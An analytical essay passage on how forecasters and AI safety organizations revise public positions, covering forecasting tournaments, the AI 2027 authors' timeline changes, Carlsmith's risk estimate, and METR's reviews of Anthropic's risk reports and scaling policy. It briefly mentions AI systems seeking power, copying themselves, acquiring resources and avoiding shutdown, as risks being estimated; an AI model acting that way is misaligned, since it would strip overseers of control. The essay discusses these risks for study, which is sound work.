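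On average, these forecasters made 2.0 forecasts per question, including the first, and moved 20 percentage points each time they revised. "Superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each season, made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved only 11 points, though by then they worked in teams. Within the main group, a typical untrained forecaster had a Brier score of about 0.36. According to the researchers' model, someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question would score 0.33, and someone who made 1.1 would score 0.39. Moving about 10 points per revision rather than 31 was associated with the same improvement in score.

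Frequent revisions and small revisions seem to reflect different strengths. People who moved in small steps were more accurate from the beginning, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others but became more accurate over the course of a question. They also read more of the news stories that the website linked to and scored higher on open-mindedness.

Deliberately making smaller revisions would therefore make forecasts less accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated people's final forecasts as if every revision had been smaller, Brier scores were up to 4% worse. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved scores by only 0.3%. The median forecaster would have done best with revisions about 10% larger. By comparison, a fox who moved 59% of the required amount would have needed revisions about 70% larger, and a hedgehog who moved 19% would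 have needed revisions more than five times as large. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the experts were revising their confidence in a theory and the tournament forecasters were revising the probability of an event.

Forecasters sometimes need to make small revisions even when there is no news. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening within 100 days and thinks it equally likely on each day. If 50 days pass without the event, the chance that it happens in the remaining 50 is about 11%, so the forecaster should no longer say 20%. A forecaster who lowers the number every week makes several correct revisions without reconsidering anything about the world. A count of revisions therefore includes these routine adjustments as well as changes of mind.

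Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who more often re-entered the same number tended to be slightly less accurate, though the link was weak and did not appear in every group they examined. Repeating a forecast is not necessarily defensive, because a forecast should sometimes stay the same after new information.

The evidence that training affects forecasting is somewhat stronger, because the researchers assigned training at random. About an hour of instruction improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10%. Trained forecasters made revisions that were 12% smaller. They also seemed to revise about 15% more often, though the difference in frequency could be due to chance. The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to combine several sources, but it did not tell them to make small revisions. Smaller revisions statistically accounted for 29% of the improvement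 in accuracy, but this may only mean that trained people made better first forecasts.

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found a link between complex written reasons and accuracy across several tournaments. They analyzed only the first explanation a person gave for each question, so their results don't show whether good forecasters weigh opposing views when they revise.

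### Why a recorded forecast need not freeze an opinion

Tournament questions are precise enough that a forecaster can't easily reinterpret them later. If the question is whether an event will happen before June 1, a forecaster who wrongly said yes can't claim to have been "wrong only on timing". An expert who predicts that a regime "will eventually fall" can stand by that prediction for decades without being proved wrong.

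The scoring also made it costly to keep an outdated forecast. The organizers scored each forecast every day and carried it forward until the forecaster changed it. Take a forecaster who has 70% on record but now privately believes 54%. By the forecaster's own estimate, each day at 70% will score 0.548 on average, while each day at 54% would score 0.497. The difference is always twice the square of the gap:

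2 × (0.70 − 0.54)² = 0.051

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has a 54% chance of happening gets the best expected score by reporting 54%. Staying silent didn't help either, because anyone who had not yet answered a question received the average score of those in the same group who had.

Revising forecasts was also a normal part of the task, since the organizers invited people to do it whenever they liked and the training covered how. Falk and Zimmermann's model, in which people stick to a wrong answer to look competent, suggests another reason revising was easier. A tournament publishes accuracy rankings, which give its audience a better sign of skill than consistency.

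Precision and a reward for accuracy are not enough by themselves, since the committed students in the pea experiment had both and still revised too little. Unlike tournament forecasters, they had not expected new information and had no chance to learn from repeated scores. If the tournament explanation is right, much of the forecasters' willingness to revise must come from knowing from the start that they will revise, or from seeing many times that revising improves their scores. None of the studies described here separated the effects of these features.

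Even in the tournament, the average forecaster in the main group revised their forecasts on only 43 of the 113 questions they answered. Some of the other forecasts probably needed no revision, but the scoring rule clearly did not make everyone pay constant attention.

### What else could explain the difference

The tournament attracted people who like forecasting. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, 94% of participants had completed four years of higher education, and many had come through professional societies and science blogs. Tetlock told a class at Edge (2015) that the reputation gained from the earlier expert study had helped the Good Judgment Project recruit better forecasters, though he did not think this was the main reason it won. People who volunteer to have their accuracy scored may be unusually willing to learn they were wrong. The political experts also volunteered, but they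 had spent years building a view of their subject, and such a view is harder to give up than a probability estimate about a missile test.

The forecasters also had little to lose. They received gift certificates worth $150 or $250 for making at least one forecast on 25 or more questions, regardless of accuracy. The 50 most accurate people in each group appeared on a leaderboard. Nobody lost a job over a bad Brier score or had to tell a donor that last year's strategy rested on a mistake. It is hard to say whether higher stakes would help or hurt, since they would give people more reason to be accurate but also more reason to protect themselves.

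Tournament forecasters had no followers, but a commentator who drops a well-known prediction may disappoint readers who shared it, and an organization may already have hired staff because of it. Commentators may also face pressure to sound certain. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that the media most prize qualities that tend to go with poor judgment, including single-minded determination. However, wanting to influence people doesn't seem to explain the hedgehogs' poor record. LeCompte reports that experts who cared more about influence than accuracy were no more likely to be hedgehogs and no less accurate.

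The effect of publicity remains untested. Tetlock's experts defended their mistakes even though they were anonymous and the public could not hold their forecasts against them. They did have to answer to a researcher, though, and some may have taken similar positions in public elsewhere. The forecasters whom Atanasov and colleagues studied worked alone and couldn't see one another's predictions, so their forecasts were on record but hardly public. Other forecasters worked in teams and could see their teammates' predictions, but they also shared information and advice, so comparing them with people who worked alone would not isolate the effect of being seen.

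The tournament method also depends on questions that are settled fairly soon. Half of the questions that Atanasov and colleagues used lasted 81 days or less, so forecasters had many chances to see that a revision had helped. They would get few such chances with claims about how politics works or what a technology will do in thirty years. Later tournaments on AI risk have this problem because some of their questions will not be settled for decades.

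## How authors of public AI forecasts have revised them

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts are harder to revise than the tournament forecasts were, because the questions stay open for years, no scoring rule rewards a prompt revision, and forecasters publish under their own names. Some have still revised their forecasts repeatedly, moving their dates both earlier and later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland both work at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, and have left an unusually complete record of their revisions.

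### From *AI 2027* to later dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) described how AI might progress from 2025 through 2027, when AI systems in their scenario take over AI research and become superintelligent. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving, were later. This is consistent, because someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the milestone will probably arrive later.

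The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 figures are calculated from a later statement that both medians had moved about a year and a half closer.

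| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | no new figure | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | no new figure |
| November 2025 | about 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland attributed the July 2025 change to corrections to the group's forecasting model and to "downlift", which apparently refers to a finding that month that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The November change followed early results from a new model. Kokotajlo revised his forecast in August after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and said in November that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

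In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explained a similar revision. The evaluation organization METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. That length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought even faster progress was quite possible, including systems that could handle eight-hour tasks by August, but this had not happened. Fast progress can therefore be a good reason to push a forecast back if the forecaster had expected even faster progress.

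Like a tournament forecast, a median date for AGI should sometimes move even when there is no news. Suppose that at the start of 2025 someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving that year, 20% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 15% in 2028. The median is the end of 2027. If 2025 passes without AGI, 90% of the original probability remains, and half of that is 45%. The years 2026 and 2027 account for 40%, and the other 5% is a third of the probability given to 2028. The median is therefore now a third of the way through 2028, four months later than before, although the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Kokotajlo's median moved by roughly two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half, so the passage of time explains only a small part of either change.

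These revisions are good evidence that a well-known public stance need not stop people from changing their minds. They made the scenario's title look premature and weakened the authors' own case for urgent action. Newspapers also treated the revision as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027".

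The AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared the old modal year with the new model's output, which used Lifland's settings instead of Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029. The group also accepted some blame, because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new modal year. Most readers had seen only the year in the title, which was earlier than either man's median.

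### Why they say they changed their minds

Earlier revisions were larger. Kokotajlo's median went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 in December 2022. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. Some of these figures are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, is derived from a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

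Lifland moved the forecast earlier five times in a row before moving it later. If a forecaster uses all the available evidence, each revision should be hard to predict from the last one, since any foreseeable change should already be in the forecast. A long run in one direction therefore suggests that the early revisions were too small. Five revisions can't prove this, because AI may have surprised Lifland several times. In 2022, Lifland said that the results on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge had been much better than expected.

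The reasons for other changes are less clear. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why the median fell to 2038, and thinks the later move to 2035 came at least partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. In 2021 Lifland had deliberately discounted the views of people in AI safety, reasoning that the field attracts those who expect AGI soon. In Tetlock's experiments, people who knew their audience's views and had time to think shifted toward those views. Lifland may have done the same or may have learned from good arguments, and a dated list of medians can't show which.

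Kokotajlo was similarly candid about moving the forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. The main reason was an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. Kokotajlo added that earlier events, such as a slowdown in gains from training larger models, had probably made the argument convincing. If so, the argument gave Kokotajlo a way to justify a change that was already under way. Published reasons are useful because others can check them, but they may not be what changed the forecaster's mind.

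### Criticism of the model

Critics challenged the model behind *AI 2027* soon after it appeared. One pseudonymous critic found flaws in how it was built and discussed them privately with the authors, and Lifland's revision followed in July. Others argued that the model mostly expressed its authors' existing beliefs as equations, so it would persuade only people who already expected an early acceleration. That criticism is largely fair, but the equations at least let outsiders find the assumption that matters most.

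The replacement, the AI Futures Model, drew a similar complaint. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 parameters in it and offered an alternative with eight. Changing one of the 33, which controls whether each doubling of task length gets easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Nobody can measure that parameter directly, so an author could change it to revise the forecast by two decades, or to avoid revising it.

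In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged this weakness and added two other ways of estimating the date. One used the revenue of AI companies. The other, which the authors preferred, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. In its simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponded to an uplift of 20. That requires

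log₂(19/1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

or about 21 months, which leads to around May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic employees implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would have given late 2027. Kokotajlo used five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower. Respect for colleagues' judgment thus moved this particular estimate by about half a year.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same person had chosen the inputs to all three. The authors conceded that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed, although they had mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

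### The reversal in 2026

By then the forecasts had been moving earlier for several months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested AI models had kept improving quickly on METR's measure, and both men shortened their estimates of how long that measure takes to double, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4.

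Kokotajlo also lowered the task length that AI would have to handle reliably before it could replace programmers, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change may well have been right, but it was a judgment about what the measurements mean, and a forecaster who wanted to keep a later date could have left the requirement at three years.

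The group also used the specific predictions it had published in *AI 2027* to check for its own errors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised the figure to 75%.

The August update made only a small further change, toward earlier dates. At the time, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. That milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

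On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their individual estimates of the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They named METR's report as the main reason for the update.

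Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A surprise of this size should reduce confidence in the model as well as change its output. Suppose someone was 90% sure that the model was about right, and thought that if it was wrong, a speed-up like this had a 40% chance. The odds that the model is about right become

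90/10 × 4/40 = 0.9

or about 47%.

In one method, the authors kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new speed-up. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. This follows the logic of Bayes' rule, but it relies on a small and unusual set of results from a model that had just failed. Simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and the authors admitted they had not worked out why the model was wrong.

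It is hard to say whether the revision was the right size. METR would not have been surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration throughout that range, its contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4, so treating 1.7 as exact would be an overreaction. But several of the simpler methods also support early dates using other data, including staff surveys and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs. Much of that data comes from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent.

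Lifland's assessment of an earlier forecast shows that it is risky to draw lessons before the outcome is known. In 2025 the group's model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 Lifland was glad of that choice because 2030 looked more accurate. By November Lifland expected a superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027, before either date.

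The forecasts are also hard to compare because what they predict has changed. The forecasters have switched between superhuman coders, automated coders, superhuman researchers and AGI. Until August 2026 they had not agreed whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. They then chose the second, which may explain part of any difference between earlier and later forecasts.

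### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who often interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had been a prominent skeptic of predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive soon. In June 2025 he argued on the podcast's website that AI models could not do ordinary office work well because they don't learn on the job as people do (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). According to a summary of *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human white-collar worker by 2032. In December he wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that if models did not soon learn in this way, AGI was not imminent.

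On November 13, 2026, Patel (2026) announced a much shorter timeline in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel cited METR's report and figures from two AI companies. Over one summer, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of AI a day to more than $7,000. At Anthropic, AI "led" over 26% of research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Patel also gave great weight to AI's progress in mathematics, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He reasoned that AI research, like much of mathematics, has many problems where a computer can check whether an attempt worked.

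Patel kept the earlier argument about learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published 11 days later, Patel still held that current models are worse than people at almost everything and noted that GPT-6 could not edit videos for the podcast. Patel now argues that AI can become very good at AI research without this ability to learn, and that the research will then produce it.

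This could be read as a way of changing a conclusion without admitting a mistake or, more charitably, as recognizing that the old argument was sound but incomplete. Others had raised the missing step with Patel in 2025, when Patel still thought that learning on the job would take until about 2032. The new evidence was that AI was already speeding up research, which bears directly on that step. This looks like a real revision, although Patel gave no probabilities to show how large it should have been.

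Patel's change of mind is not independent of the AI Futures Project's. Both relied on METR's report, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help researching and writing the essay. The new evidence did not persuade everyone. Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil later that month, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

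### Forecasters who were not defending a public position

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Patel are easy to study because they announced their revisions. If a commentator predicted in 2023 that AGI was 50 years away and has not mentioned it since, there is no public record of whether they reconsidered or changed their mind. Nobody knows what Kokotajlo would have believed in 2025 if he had not published a famous scenario. The three may also have had something to gain from revising, because their readers tend to admire people who change their minds and explain why. In Falk and Zimmermann's model, by contrast, the audience rewards consistency.

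Studies that recruit people and record everyone's estimates include those who don't revise them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked with others from their own group, and finally joined mixed teams in which they had incentives to persuade one another.

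The superforecasters and AI experts hardly converged. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The institute published the results mainly as group medians, so participants could change their estimates without having to retract anything in public.

In 2023 the institute tried a smaller, more intensive format with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks discussing why they disagreed. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptical group's was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially toward the other.

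If each group had considered the other's judgment as good as its own, both should have moved a long way. One simple compromise takes the geometric mean of the two odds:

√(1/4 × 1/832) ≈ 1/58

This corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%. Neither group came close to it, so each evidently trusted its own judgment much more.

Most of the skeptics were generalist forecasters who probably had no reputation as AI skeptics to protect, so publicity cannot be the only obstacle to changing one's mind. But the participants had recorded their estimates and then defended them to one another for weeks, and the pea experiment suggests that recording an estimate can be enough to make people cling to it. Some of the worried experts had probably also argued for their views in public. The study had no comparison group that heard the same arguments without first giving an estimate.

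The participants may also have been right not to change their forecasts much. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap on average. People who disagree about how the world works over a century can see the same short-term evidence and have little reason to revise their forecasts.

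The institute has since checked the tournament's shorter-term forecasts, and reported in 2025 that participants had underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had, and that Todd's own published forecasts had also predicted progress that was too slow.

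These errors give the skeptics a reason to expect faster progress, but not necessarily extinction. In the institute's analysis, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. Someone who doubts that AGI would turn against people could reasonably expect it ten years sooner than before and keep the same estimate of the danger. To find out whether the 2022 participants changed their forecasts, the institute would have to ask them the same questions again, including those who have lost interest or would rather not revisit their first answers.

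## How AI safety organizations have reviewed positions and strategies

When an organization revises a published position, it may also have to revise the grants, jobs or company rules that depend on it. The cases below involve a grantmaker, an AI company and a research institute. Most of the positions changed, but the records rarely show that criticism caused the change. Review most clearly affected specific claims that a reviewer could check.

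### Carlsmith's estimate and its reviewers

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, posted a draft report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity would permanently lose power to AI systems that seek it. Carlsmith split the question into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

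| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that plans and understands its situation becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

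Multiplying the six gives the overall estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review the draft, and Carlsmith published their comments with replies in December 2021. The lowest of the reviewers' own estimates was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was more than 77%, from Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Kokotajlo gave 65% and Lifland 30%.

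Carlsmith could have guessed which side some of his reviewers would take, since Soares's institute had warned of an AI catastrophe for years, but no single answer would have pleased them all. A divided audience may therefore encourage self-criticism much as an audience with unknown views does, though the experiments described earlier did not test this.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The published reviews fell on both sides of 5%, so this was not simply a move toward what most reviewers thought. Carlsmith may have found the more worried reviewers convincing, reacted to a year of progress in AI, or thought about it for longer. The brief note announcing the new figure gave no new probabilities for the six steps, so readers can't tell which of them changed. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, would double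 the estimate.

The 5% figure had been public for months when these reviews appeared, so they are also a poor example of review before commitment. Calling the report a draft probably made the figure easier to change, but Carlsmith still had to correct it in public.

In 2023 Carlsmith worked with Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, to put the same steps to superforecasters, whose typical estimates were well below 5%. That year Carlsmith also argued in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that people who expect to be more worried once they see advanced AI up close should be more worried already. By the same principle, a long run of revisions in one direction is suspicious. Carlsmith left for Anthropic in November 2025. Nobody can score the estimate for decades unless the catastrophe happens first.

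### Paying people to disagree

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on two questions: how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The organizers hoped to find considerations that would change their own views.

They also published the range of the judges' probabilities, about 10% to 45% on the first question and 5% to 50% on the second. Entrants therefore knew roughly what the judges thought and had a reason to stay close to those views if they wanted a prize. The judges don't appear to have rewarded this. Most of the six winning essays, announced in September, argued that AGI was further away or less dangerous than many people in AI safety believed. One cited low interest rates as evidence that financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years.

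Open Philanthropy said that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays and sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. It did not report whether any judge's probability had changed. Publishing the two ranges again in September would have given at least a rough answer.

The contest was also only partly a review before commitment, because Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a major focus by 2016. The essays questioned assumptions behind years of existing grants, though they could still have influenced later ones. The organization, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has continued to fund AI safety. That doesn't show whether the essays changed its views, since a funder could sensibly do the same whether it put the probability at 5% or 50%.

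### A correction to Anthropic's first risk report

Anthropic began publishing regular risk reports in February 2026. METR started its official review of one section on March 6, after the report had come out. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and final versions on April 27 (METR, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

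In that section Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed it met the threshold, but five had first answered differently, and Anthropic had then followed up with them. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

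Other problems were harder to fix afterwards. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The survey's table of questions referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", and Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. Employees could therefore guess which answer would cause less trouble, and people who know their audience's view often shift their own views toward it. METR considered both problems minor and saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, although it had read only summaries of them.

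METR (2026) corrected the report's argument but still agreed that the risk was very low, though only because of evidence from outside the report, such as METR's own tests of the model. METR also warned that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could fully automate that research, which became the main issue in the next report.

### The August report and the November announcement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its published rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, took effect on July 8. The policy includes a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold's two main conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the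 reason.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) applied the policy to models up to July 15. Anthropic published it on August 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and updated its warnings to investors in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and in a second amendment eight days later. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares the wording of the filings. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) gives the dates of METR's access to Anthropic's data.

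| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 12 | METR gains access to Anthropic's internal data |
| August 14 | Anthropic reports that progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| October 29 | METR's access ends |
| November 2 | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past, and says it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
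| November 5 | METR publishes its review of the August report and its own assessment |
| November 9 | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, and that the public report understated the acceleration.

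METR had read a private version of the report, whose figures implied a factor of 1.97. At that pace, a year of progress at the old rate takes about 185 days, compared with about 183 at a factor of exactly 2. So "less than a factor of 2" described the estimate accurately but didn't show readers how close it was to 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

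The measurements are too imprecise to settle such a close question. METR's main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores estimated that progress after October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were.

Anthropic could have predicted that METR would ask about acceleration, because METR had raised the issue in the spring, but the answer was harder to predict. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research substantially. METR's conclusion is more persuasive because it was not defending an earlier position.

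The November 10 announcement may not have been a response to METR's criticism five days earlier. Anthropic had told investors on November 2 that it might soon meet the threshold, before METR published anything about the acceleration. METR could still have influenced Anthropic privately, because it had been talking to Anthropic's researchers for months and Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text before publication.

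New data could also explain the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that speed-up estimates based on Anthropic's own model documents had risen from at least 1.5 in late September to about 1.7 before METR's 1.9. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to keep its description of important risks up to date.

Anthropic did not retract its August statement. The August figure described progress it had observed, while the November announcement was based on progress it expected. The November 9 statement was about a single model, so it doesn't contradict the announcement made the next day. The rule had not changed, because the July version of the policy already counted expected acceleration.

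Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's expectations changed between August and November. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers speed up.

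Anthropic had more power over some of METR's other reviews but used it less. It could have vetoed both the spring review and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of a different part of the August report. It redacted nothing from either. The reviewers in both cases had also seen much less of Anthropic's internal data.

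### A commitment that became a recommendation

The Responsible Scaling Policy has also changed more fundamentally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original September 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and in the current version Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic had previously promised to stop development under certain conditions. It no longer does, but in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

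Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It was also becoming harder to show that a model was below a threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that ruling out that a model had reached one of its research thresholds required more subjective judgments than it would like.

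The argument about competition had appeared in earlier versions of the policy. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Versions from 2024 and 2025 added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without similar safeguards, and the rewrite made this exception the normal case.

Anthropic may have learned between 2023 and 2026 that other companies and governments would not follow its example as it had hoped. But the old commitment was also about to become harder to keep, because the company's models were approaching the thresholds. Either reason would have been enough to prompt a rewrite, and readers can't tell from a published explanation which mattered more.

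*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, says one early goal was to make developers hurry to prepare safeguards. It describes the mechanism as a rule against training a model with certain capabilities until specific protections are in place. Such a rule works only if the company expects to obey it even when doing so is against its interests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. That is reasonable, but a company that can drop a commitment when it becomes inconvenient will find it harder to make a credible one later.

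Readers influenced the new policy's wording more than its main idea. After the policy came out, some pointed out that its threshold, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, could also be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out the second reading within six weeks. In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but on the productivity reading those answers would have put Anthropic far beyond the threshold.

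### MIRI's move away from technical research

Soares's institute, MIRI, spent most of the 2010s on mathematical research into how to make very capable AI safe. In 2017 it began a new research program, and in 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private by default. Outside experts therefore had little chance to find flaws in the work while it was going on.

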